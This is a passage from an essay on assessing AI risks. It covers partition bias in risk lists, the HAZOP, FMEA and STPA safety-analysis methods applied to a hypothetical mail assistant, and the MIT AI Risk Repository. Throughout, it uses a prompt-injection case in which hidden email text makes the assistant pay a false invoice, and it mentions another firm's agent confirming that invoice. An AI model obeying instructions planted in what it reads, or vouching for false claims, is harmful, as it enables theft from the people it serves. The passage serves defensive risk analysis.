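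Suppose an assessor has to divide the mail assistant's serious failures among types, and believes that 40% will be attacks by outsiders, 50% the assistant's own mistakes and 10% misunderstandings with other firms' agents. One list has these three entries. Another has six, because it separates attacks that come through a message, a web page, a stolen password or tampered software. Let λ be 0.3, so that the assessor's beliefs still get most of the weight.

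| Type of failure | Belief | Start, list of three | Estimate, list of three | Start, list of six | Estimate, list of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by outsiders | 40% | 33% | 38% | 67% (four entries) | 48% |
| The assistant's own mistakes | 50% | 33% | 45% | 17% | 40% |
| Misunderstandings with other agents | 10% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 12% |

Mistakes rank first on the list of three, but attacks rank first on the list of six if somebody adds up the four kinds of attack, even though the assessor's beliefs are the same. Listed separately, each kind of attack gets only 12%, compared with 40% for mistakes, so attacks can drop down the ranking as fraud did when the firm split it by supplier.

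Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping options differently also changes how people divide money among beneficiaries. If the firm splits its testing budget evenly across the entries, attacks get a third of it under one list and two thirds under the other.

### How much of the effect is a mistake?

Some of the apparent neglect in the car experiment may be a reasonable reading of vague categories. A student who thinks of a worn spark plug would put it under the ignition system if the diagram includes that category, and may otherwise put it under the engine. The share for "all other problems" then stays low even though the student remembered the fault.

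Readers may also trust the list. If they assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes, it makes sense to assign a small share to the rest. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations against the one based on memory. They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and studied separately which causes people could think of and which category they put them in. Ambiguity contributed to the effect, but they identified biased recall as a broad threat to such estimates. Both ambiguity and biased recall could affect how people assess the assistant's takeover by a hidden instruction, which could count as an attack or as a mistake.

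Redelmeier and colleagues offer several arguments against the idea that people take a question or a list as a hint about the answer. If people took a question as a hint that the outcome it named was likely, their estimates for two opposite outcomes should add up to more than 100%. But medical students gave the heart attack patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay when asked about survival and a 21% chance of dying when asked about death, a total of 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. These arguments are stronger for the probabilities than for the CT scan, since a student could reasonably take a list of serious diagnoses as advice to rule them out.

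Fox and Clemen argue that recall, ambiguity and the wish to please the experimenter can't fully explain the partition dependence they found. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject but didn't vanish, and even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier partition experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich. Peer Community In, which organised the review, reports a sample of 603 Americans, large enough to give a high chance of detecting the original effects. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker, and one of the four studies found no consistent support. Their report, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, describes partition dependence as real but more dependent on context than they had expected. The λ of 0.3 in the example is therefore an assumption, and the right value for a given assessor could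 be lower.

These experiments used cars, patients and college courses, so applying their results to AI risk lists is an inference. It is plausible partly because knowledge weakens the bias, and assessors of new AI systems have far fewer past cases to learn from than a mechanic has. But caution is warranted because the participants worked alone on short questionnaires, while an AI developer's assessors can argue with one another, read test results and revise the list itself. Many assessors also rate each danger separately instead of dividing 100 points among categories. For them, the physicians' total of 164% is a better guide to how their ratings may go wrong than the car diagram.

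### Attempts to correct the bias

Warning people that a list may leave things out isn't enough to correct their estimates, since every student in the car experiment had read that the diagram was probably incomplete. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities helps somewhat. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge frequencies, their estimates for the parts still add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but by a smaller margin. However, the car question already asked for a frequency, as a number out of 100.

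*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability. Their answers still depended on the number of entries in the list, even though a person who knows nothing could answer "between 0 and 100%" under any list.

Redelmeier and colleagues see no simple way to eliminate the effect. They recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than one specific diagnosis with an unspecified remainder. For the mail assistant, this would mean splitting "mistakes" as finely as "attacks". Doing so helps people consider dangers they would otherwise forget, but someone must still judge what counts as a similar level of detail, and equal numbers of entries would still pull the estimates toward equality.

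Another approach is to keep the list and correct people's estimates afterward. Clemen and Ulu build on their model to reduce partition dependence. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs take a similar approach to the weights that people give to the criteria in a decision. In the example, an analyst who knew that λ was 0.3 could subtract the 20 points that come from equal shares from the estimate of 48% for attacks, divide the remaining 28 by 0.7, and recover the assessor's belief of 40%. But λ differs between people and topics, and using the wrong value would introduce a new error.

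A firm that doesn't know λ can still copy the design of the experiments by giving a random half of its assessors the list of three and the other half the list of six. If one half puts attacks at 38% and the other at 48%, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the ten-point difference comes from the list. The firm then has reason to distrust any ranking that depends on a smaller difference.

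## HAZOP, FMEA and STPA: what each method finds in one AI assistant

The people in those experiments judged lists that somebody else had written. Engineers who have to write the list themselves can use a method that generates the entries, so less depends on what comes to mind. Three widely used methods are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). HAZOP teams go through a system's flows, FMEA analysts its components, and STPA analysts the commands one part gives another.

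### HAZOP: deviations in a flow

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, and Rausand (2005) traces it to the British company ICI in 1963. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, describe the classical form. A team from several disciplines, with an independent leader, meets once detailed drawings of the plant exist. The work then goes as follows:

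1. The team picks one flow on the drawing, such as coolant moving through a pipe.
2. It combines the flow with a guideword ("no", "more", "less", "reverse" or "other than") to describe a departure from what the designers intended, such as no coolant.
3. It looks for causes and consequences of that departure, and for safeguards that already deal with it.
4. If the safeguards look inadequate, it records an action for somebody to carry out, then moves on to the next guideword.

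HAZOP's guidewords can be applied to the mail assistant's five flows: staff instructions, incoming mail, search results, outgoing messages and payments. Applying five guidewords to each flow gives 25 prompts. "More" applied to payments suggests that the assistant could pay a bill twice. "No" applied to incoming mail suggests that a final demand could end up in the spam folder. "Other than" applied to incoming mail leads to the hijack, in which a message that should only inform the assistant contains an order.

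The team could also find the hijack by starting from the payments and asking how money might go to someone other than a real creditor. Rushton and colleagues see this repetition as a strength because it gives the team a second chance to spot a scenario, but they add that it makes meetings tedious. It could also lead to double counting if the team enters both findings in the register.

A team that finishes all 25 prompts has considered every guideword for every flow, but it may not have found the dangers behind them. Rushton and colleagues write that this "depends critically" on the skill of the leader and the team. "Other than" is the hardest guideword because it covers everything the more specific ones leave out. People who have never heard of hidden instructions could consider "other than ordinary mail", write down only "spam" and miss the hidden instructions.

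### FMEA: ways a component can fail

FMEA works from the parts up to the whole. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, apply it in five steps:

1. Divide the system into components.
2. State what each component is supposed to do.
3. List the ways in which it could fail to do so, with the causes and the effects on the whole system.
4. Score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. The result, the *risk priority number*, runs from 1 to 125.
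5. Choose countermeasures.

Sulaman and colleagues analysed a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. They scored a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking 5 for severity, 4 for probability and 4 for detection, which multiply to 80, the joint highest number. An attacker who poses as one of the car's measuring devices also scored 5 for severity, but only 1 for probability and 3 for detection. That gives 15, the lowest of all 21 entries, and they use this case to show that the number can be misleading. A low probability makes sense for a part that rarely wears out, but an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again.

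The mail assistant's components include a mail connection, a language model, a search tool and a payment tool. FMEA easily covers failures of the payment tool, which might send the wrong amount or stop responding. The hijack is harder to place because each component did its usual job. The mail connection delivered a message, the model followed an instruction and the payment tool paid. The hijack gets an entry only if the analyst counts obeying text in a message as a failure of the model, and an analyst who already knows about the attack is most likely to do so.

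### STPA: commands that are unsafe in context

In 2014 a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded while operators were restarting it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recounts how a liquid used to warm the reactors reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Earlier tests had shown that the two did not react, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. When the liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst, even though the protection system and the relief valves worked as designed.

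Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents like this one. She treats safety as a matter of control, with broken parts as only one of the ways to lose it. The method has four steps, shown here for the mail assistant:

1. The analysts list the losses that the firm wants to prevent, such as stolen money and leaked files, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system, for example one in which the assistant can pay somebody whom the firm doesn't owe.
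2. They draw a control diagram, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Managers instruct the assistant, the assistant instructs the bank, and the bank's records show which payments have gone out.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The assistant might fail to pay a bill that is due, pay one that the firm doesn't owe, pay before the goods arrive, or continue a regular payment after the contract has ended. These are the method's four types of unsafe command: not given, given wrongly, badly timed, and stopped too soon or applied too long.
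4. They look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on some model of the current situation, and that model can be wrong. The assistant might pay the false invoice because it has treated text in a message as an order from a manager.

Analysts can do step 3 without knowing about hidden instructions. "Pays a bill that the firm doesn't owe" is already on the list, and they must then explain how it could happen. This gives them a specific question to answer, though they may still fail to think of the right explanation.

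### Three dangers in the mail assistant

The table applies the methods to the hijack and to two dangers in which no component breaks. In the first, two managers each approve the same invoice without telling the other, and the assistant pays it twice because the bank's records don't update until the next morning. In the second, the supplier's AI agent confirms that the false invoice is genuine.

| Danger | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
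|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the assistant pay | Yes, under "other than" for incoming mail | Only if obeying a message counts as a failure of the model | Yes, as a payment that nobody at the firm ordered |
| Two managers approve one invoice | Yes, under "more" for payments, though the team must still find the cause | Only the double payment, probably as a defect in the payment tool | Yes, because two people give the same command and the bank's records arrive late |
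| The supplier's agent confirms a false invoice | The false reply, but not the reason for it | No, because the agent isn't one of the firm's components | The false reply, but not the reason for it unless the diagram includes the supplier |

For the double payment, FMEA leads to the wrong repair. The firm needed to settle which manager approves what, but an engineer could spend weeks testing the payment tool and find nothing wrong. STPA's control diagram makes the unsettled approvals hard to overlook, because drawing it requires the analyst to decide where the arrow to the assistant begins.

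The supplier's agent is a problem for all three methods. Analysts who stop at the edge of the firm can still note that a reply from outside may be false, and the firm could then check every invoice against its own orders. To learn why the reply was false, they have to add the agent to the diagram and ask what information it uses. The agent checks whether the firm is a customer, not whether the supplier sent the invoice. As with the reactors that shared a site, analysts can see the danger once they draw a larger boundary. But the firm may have no right to inspect the supplier's agent, and a hundred suppliers could add a hundred boxes to the diagram.

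### FMEA and STPA on the same systems

For the collision system, Sulaman and colleagues compared their FMEA with an STPA that one of them had carried out earlier. They counted each failure mode in the FMEA as a hazard. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a combined total of 30 different hazards.

They report that the two lists had 13 hazards in common, but that is the count from the FMEA list. Two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each, so the 13 FMEA entries correspond to 11 STPA hazards. FMEA also found 8 hazards that STPA missed, and STPA found 11 that FMEA missed. If the shared hazards are counted as 11, there were 30 in total, of which a firm using only FMEA would have found 19 and a firm using only STPA would have found 22.

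The overlap between the two methods' findings allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second. The same calculation here gives 22 × 19 / 11, or 38 hazards, which would mean that both analyses missed eight. It assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. If both analysts tended to notice the same obvious hazards, the number they missed is probably larger.

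The kinds of hazard on the two lists also differed less than supporters of STPA might expect. The two methods did about equally well on software errors, and neither found any human errors. Two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found came from interactions between components, and none of the eight that only FMEA found did. In this comparison, only the FMEA included the attacker posing as a measuring device, although Leveson argues that STPA covers deliberate harm as well as accidents.

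One person carried out each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five years in research, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The researchers estimated afterward that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) more carefully separated the effect of the method from that of the person using it. They divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or a collision warning system for aircraft. The groups had to write safety requirements for the software, such as a condition under which the train door must stay shut.

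| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA but produced about a third more requirements, so it also produced more per minute. The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", shows how much each method contributed to the total found, not its share of all the requirements there were to find. The three shares add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two methods led to the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates more than once. The column therefore doesn't show how much all three methods missed.

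The second column has a different weakness, because it counts types of requirement using a taxonomy that the researchers built partly from a NASA list of software hazards and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. A method that directs people to control flaws should score well on it. The students also had little experience of safety analysis and only two hours of training per method, so the results are better evidence about beginners than about professionals.

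### A HAZOP study and the fire that followed

Accidents are a harder test because the dangers they reveal were certainly there. Leveson reports a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues on a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened, which led to 436 actions, and independent reviewers had checked the work for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not noticed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever the methanator unit shut down automatically.

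A second team then applied STPA to the plant, using only documents from before it opened and knowing nothing about the fire. It had less than half as many people as the first team and less than half the time. It identified the missing valve function and recommended the correction the plant had made after the fire. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team had dealt well with blocked valves and similar faults, but not with functions missing from the automation or with conflicting commands from people and machines.

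The main test was bound to go against HAZOP, because the plant had already had an accident that its HAZOP missed. A fair comparison would also include plants where STPA was used first and something still went wrong. Leveson, who invented STPA, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. But the case does show that 436 actions are not evidence of completeness. Taylor (1981) proposes a more useful standard in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant during construction and operation. Analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

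Two studies called HAZOP may also have little in common. When Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten companies with offshore installations, most had altered the industry's guidelines in their own ways. Some recorded an entry for every guideword, while others recorded only the items that led to an action, so a later reader couldn't tell whether the team had considered a danger and dismissed it or never thought of it. Start-up, shutdown and maintenance are often more dangerous than normal running (the Moerdijk plant exploded during a start-up), and the companies also differed in how they handled these stages.

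### STPA at Google and on AI systems

Google has used STPA on software that doesn't control physical machinery. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) illustrates the method with an outage from 2021. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota from it. The designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one received notice of the pending cut. When the delay ended, the service lost capacity it needed.

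In STPA's terms, this was a command given wrongly because of bad feedback. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had studied the program's calculations closely but understood much less about the information going into them, a pattern they see in many systems. It applies to the mail assistant too, because holding every payment for a day protects the firm only if somebody sees the list of held payments.

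Google's engineers report that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that the analyses have revealed hundreds of scenarios Google could fix before they caused outages. One engineer has applied STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of internal systems over five years, according to a workshop announcement by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) in *STPA for Software Workshop*. This is good evidence that STPA is practical for large software systems, but weaker evidence that it prevents outages, because Google's engineers haven't published a count of outages with and without it or said how many of the scenarios were likely to happen.

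Researchers have also adapted STPA to systems that learn. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method by adding decisions made during development to the control diagram. For the mail assistant, the diagram would include whoever trains and updates the language model. The extended method revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, though it took longer and was more complex. *RL-STPA* (2026) reworks the steps for programs that learn by trial and error, where no engineer wrote the rules that produce a command.

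*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI system that helps engineers carry out safety analyses. The control diagram includes the language model, a layer that validates its output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls which results leave the tool, and the engineer on call. The paper argues that analysts always apply STPA to systems such as aircraft or infusion pumps and never to the tool they are using, although a faulty tool could hide a hazard in those systems.

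### Cost and skill

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes STPA for software with machine learning, describes the method as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly where lives are at stake. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could speed up the search for unsafe commands and the scenarios that lead to them. That might make the method practical for a firm with one mail assistant. But if the assistant and the tool that analyses it run on the same model, one blind spot could affect both, a common cause like those in the reactors.

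Google's attempts to teach STPA show how much the method depends on the people who use it. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that one major challenge was teaching people how much detail to put in the control diagram. A typical diagram at Google uses 10 to 15 boxes to represent a system with millions of lines of code, so the analyst has to decide what to merge. Two days of training were not enough to learn this. People enjoyed a later three-day workshop that covered the whole method, but most never tried STPA on their own systems. Holthaus recommends that beginners work with an expert.

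The boxes in an STPA diagram affect which dangers get assessed, just as the categories in a taxonomy do. If an analyst draws "management" as one box, the diagram doesn't show that two managers approve the same invoice, and STPA loses its advantage over FMEA.

### Hardware methods and systems without a boundary

Some of these methods were applied to AI before researchers had settled whether they fit. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, criticises the use of FMEA and fault trees on AI. These techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software fails systematically, because a design flaw keeps causing the same failure until somebody changes the design. A failure rate for the mail assistant's language model would do little to predict the hijack, since the result depends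 on what the attacker writes. Khlaaf adds that focusing on parts misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

The results from the collision system support only some of this criticism. FMEA found software errors about as well as STPA did, so it can still be a useful source of questions. Its scores are harder to defend, as the attack with the lowest risk priority number shows.

Khlaaf's other objection applies to all three methods. Before analysts can list flows, components or commands, they need to know what the system is and where people will use it. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that, in her view, nobody can evaluate its risks as a whole. She proposed defining an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a system should work properly. The mail assistant has such limits because it serves one firm and has a fixed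 set of tools. The company that sells the underlying model can't describe its use as precisely because it doesn't know, for example, which customers will connect the model to a bank account.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI at or above human level. It excluded techniques developed for hardware reliability, although it noted that other researchers had already tried FMEA and HAZOP on AI. It included STPA but gave it the weakest of three grades, "encouraged", while risk taxonomies received the strongest. It also advised companies to combine several techniques and said that even together these would not be enough without direct tests of what a model can do. The papers that have since adapted STPA to machine learning answer part of Khlaaf's criticism because they don't rely on parts failing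 at random, but they still need a system with a boundary.

Koessler and Schuett place taxonomies at the stage where a company identifies its risks, and STPA at the later stage where it analyses them. Used this way, STPA will miss any risk that the taxonomy missed. Leveson also uses STPA to discover hazards, which makes it less dependent on a prior list, but the analyst still has to begin by listing the losses that matter. If the firm lists only losses of its own money and files, an analyst who follows every later step correctly will still not look for harm to the supplier whose name is on the false invoice.

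## The MIT AI Risk Repository: sorting by who, why and when

Analysts who must start from a list of losses don't need to write their own. The AI Risk Repository at MIT brings together 1,725 entries from 74 published classifications, according to the 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues. Each entry is one category or subcategory of risk, with a quotation and a page number from its source. Researchers also compare the repository's own categories with laws and reports of real incidents to find out which dangers get little attention. How well this works depends on how the team sorted the entries and on what the number of entries means.

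### How the researchers built it

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for works in English that proposed a general classification of AI risks. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Software that learned from the researchers' choices put the most promising articles first, and the researchers stopped screening after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant titles. They read 91 in full and kept 43. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), from the group that maintains the repository, records three later additions of 13, 9 and 9 frameworks, which bring the total to 74.

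Slattery and colleagues left out lists that dealt with a single industry, country or category of risk, so a list of dangers in hospitals, for example, could not contribute. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 edition, only eight defined "risk", and 25 did not explain their method in any detail. One researcher extracted each entry and another coded it (assigned it to categories). They followed the source's wording and tried not to guess at the intended meaning.

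### Two taxonomies instead of one

Slattery and colleagues wanted a single classification but found that their sources sorted different things. Some classified how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, with broad categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed specific hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". Noisy data can result from a mistake or sabotage, and mistakes cause many problems besides noisy data, so neither set of categories fits inside the other. The team therefore built two taxonomies and coded the entries in both.

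The causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity that causes the risk (human or AI), the intent (intentional or unintentional) and the timing (before or after deployment). Each field also has an "other" code. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

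The team built both taxonomies by trying older ones on samples of entries and changing them where they didn't fit. The domain taxonomy started from six areas of risk that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind drew up for language models in 2022. That list had no place for many technical failures or for attacks on AI systems, so the team added categories for them. One draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain, but the final version groups them with cyberattacks and other weapons. Readers can still find lethal autonomous weapons in the database, but can no longer tell from the published percentages how much attention they get.

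The domains overlap. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors, but they put each entry only in the most relevant place. This prevents double counting but makes some totals misleading. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 4% of the entries, partly because its larger subdomain covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation goes under malicious actors, in a subdomain that also includes surveillance and has another 6% of the entries.

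The domain list also mixes sorting principles, since "malicious actors" describes who acts and why, so the two taxonomies partly repeat each other. In the three subdomains for malicious actors, between 81% and 90% of entries are coded "intentional".

### The mail assistant in the entity field

The entity field records what a source presents as the main cause of a risk. The theft through the mail assistant had at least three causes. An outsider wrote the message, the firm let the assistant pay invoices without settling who must approve them, and the language model followed instructions in text that it should only have read. The theft would not have happened if any one of these had been absent. Three documents could each describe this danger differently, and a coder following the rules would probably code them as follows.

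| Description in the source | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals hide instructions in mail so that AI agents pay them | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| AI agents obey instructions hidden in mail and pay false invoices | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
| Firms give AI agents access to payments without deciding who approves them | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment, or other |

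A reader who filters the database for risks caused by AI would find only the second description. The domain can also differ, because the security subdomain covers weaknesses that attackers exploit, while the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness includes failures caused by an attacker's input. Of the security entries, 77% are coded "human" and 6% "AI", compared with 19% and 66% of the robustness entries. A weakness like the mail assistant's may therefore look like a human problem in one part of the database and an AI problem in another, perhaps because security specialists write about attackers and reliability specialists write about systems.

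Slattery and colleagues point out a similar effect with discrimination. Some writers meant to hold developers responsible, but their sentences began with words like "the model generates", so the coders had to attribute the risk to AI. In the unfair discrimination subdomain, 70% of the entries have that code. The researchers add that reducing a risk attributed to AI often requires a person to act differently. The firm could have stopped the false payment by requiring a manager's approval, without changing the model, but only the third description suggests this.

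An earlier draft called the field "actor". The team renamed it after an expert objected that the word confused AI agents with AI tools, since people kill with guns but guns are not actors. The new name avoids that objection, but the field still has no code for a system that somebody attacks or uses as a tool.

### What the "other" code absorbs

These shares are from the April 2025 edition, which had 1,612 entries. The team could code 1,390 of them in the causal taxonomy. Another 135 had too little information, and 87 did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

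| Field | Main codes | Other | What "other" includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 39%, AI 41% | 20% | Causes that are neither human nor AI, and unclear or mixed causes |
| Intent | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35% | 31% | Unstated intent, and risks that can arise either way |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% | Unstated timing, and risks that arise in both periods |

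An early draft had separate codes for "both" and "unclear". The coders merged them into "other" to keep the scheme simple, and every entry now has exactly one code in each field. This makes entries easy to count, but a tester can't tell what "other" means for a given risk. A firm needs two tests if data can leak both by accident and through an attack, but it has to find out more before designing any test if the source doesn't mention intent. For toxic content, 64% of entries have "other" for intent.

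The repository codes a risk as "intentional" when the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system. In the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, it codes 49% of the entries as both intentional and caused by AI. Someone who filters for intentional risks to study criminals will get these entries too.

How a risk's timing is classified depends on the meaning of "deployment". The team took it to mean use by end users, not just by developers. A model that its developer runs only internally would therefore count as not yet deployed, even if it already works as an agent with access to the company's systems. Slattery and colleagues suggest that dividing timing into several stages might work better than using two.

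### A new category for risks between AI systems

When Slattery and colleagues released the first version in August 2024, the domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains. The April 2025 edition has a 24th, "multi-agent risks". To describe it, the team drew on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, identified through the consultation with experts.

Before the change, a coder could put an entry about several agents in the most relevant existing subdomain or assign it only to a domain. A failure that spreads from one agent to the next might have gone under lack of robustness, and one agent deceiving another might have gone under security. Either way, the totals would not have shown multi-agent risks as a separate topic.

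In the April 2025 edition, only three documents have entries under the new multi-agent risks category, and all three joined the repository after the first version. Perhaps none of the original 43 documents listed such a risk separately, or perhaps the coders left their entries where they had first put them. If the coders did leave them there, the low share of frameworks recorded as mentioning the subject (5% in that edition and 7% in the 2026 paper) understates how often people had raised it.

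The repository's inclusion rules may also have delayed the category. They rule out lists about a single category of risk, and a strict reading would have excluded Hammond and colleagues' report, which has no entries in any other subdomain. New dangers often appear in specialised work before they reach general lists, so a repository that admits only general lists will tend to add them late.

### Why the number of entries is not a measure of danger

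The database doesn't record how likely or how severe any risk is. A subdomain has many entries if the source frameworks mention it often or divide it finely. The nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 entries, an average of 67 each, while the first 43 had brought about 770, or 18 each. The nine account for more than a third of the entries in that edition. Their longer lists raised the counts in the areas they cover, but that doesn't mean AI became more dangerous in those areas.

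Counting documents instead of entries can reverse a ranking:

- Toxic content has 8% of the entries, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm have 5%. But only 33% of the documents mention toxic content, compared with 57% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.
- Multi-agent risks have 3% of the entries, and competition between AI developers has 1%. But 21% of the documents mention competition, compared with 5% for multi-agent risks.

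Counting documents reduces the effect of long lists, but the documents aren't independent. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of them, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. If all three warn that a model may leak private data, the database has three entries for one danger. Of the 65 documents, 27 were reviews of earlier literature, and a review can repeat a risk that another document already lists. Repetition shows that many authors find a risk worth mentioning, but it is weaker evidence if the later authors took the risk from the earlier ones.

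Claims about what a framework leaves out need the same caution. In 2024 MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, announced that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks. The figure appears to refer to subdomains, since the top framework at the time had entries in 16 of the 23. In the April 2025 edition, the fullest document covered 19 of 24 subdomains, and the median document covered 8. A single entry is enough for a subdomain to count as covered, so a document can cover many subdomains while saying very little about each danger.

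### Real incidents in the same categories

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Simon Mylius, a researcher at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, developed automatic classifications of 988 of these incidents based on the MIT taxonomies. The categories' shares of the incidents differ considerably from their shares in the lists.

| Domain | Share of entries in the repository | Share of incidents |
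|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 26% | At most 4% |

The match in the top row is misleading because nearly all the incidents fall in one subdomain. Of the domain's 261 incidents, 253 concern systems that lacked capability or robustness. Only eight fall in all the other subdomains combined, which include AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities. In the repository, lack of capability or robustness accounts for only about a third of the domain's entries.

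Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up about 20% of the incidents but only 5% of the entries, so a company that planned its tests from the number of entries would probably test too little for fraud. Within the same domain, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for about six incidents, less than 1% of the total, though more than half of the documents mention them. The low count doesn't show that the documents exaggerate these risks, because a record of past incidents is a poor guide to rare and severe events, as it was for reactor meltdowns before Rasmussen's study. It is also a poor guide to gradual harms. Growing inequality or a slow loss of skills has no date on which somebody could report it, which probably explains much of the gap in the last row.

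The causal codes attribute 71% of the incidents to AI and 28% to humans, but the 71% is a poor guide to who was responsible. The codes label 416 incidents "intentional", but for the entity they label only 281 "human" and 8 "other", so at least 127 incidents must count as both intentional and caused by AI. Very few of these can involve AI with goals of its own, because that subdomain and others together have only eight incidents. More likely, people used a system deliberately and the classifier labelled the system as the main cause.

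"Other" covers only about 1% of the incidents in each causal field, compared with 20% to 31% of the repository's entries. An incident has a time, a place and people involved, whereas a list may mention only "privacy risks". The automatic classifier may also have assigned a definite code where a person would have hesitated. It used the older taxonomy of 23 subdomains, which has no category for risks between agents, so if someone reported that the supplier's agent had confirmed a false invoice, the case could not be classified as that kind of risk.

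### Laws and policies in the same categories

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) applied the domain taxonomy to laws, standards and other governance documents. CSET, whose researchers took part, reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

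The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* presents the results of an April 2026 update, which covered more than 1,000 documents from the collection as of March 23, 2026. The Initiative ranks the subdomains by how many documents cover them. The top five are security weaknesses and attacks, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The bottom five are AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

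Most of the documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals, so the ranking doesn't describe AI law worldwide. The language model also tends to record coverage that isn't there when a text uses the language of governance. Nearly every document does, so governance failure may be ranked too high. The low rankings are less doubtful, because this bias raises scores. Six documents are a small basis for choosing a classifier, though, and systematic validation is still under way.

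A low ranking also doesn't prove that a danger is unregulated. A general rule that makes firms liable for damage by their software could apply to harm between two agents without mentioning agents. The ranking shows which dangers the documents discuss, which is useful for deciding where a lawyer should look more closely.

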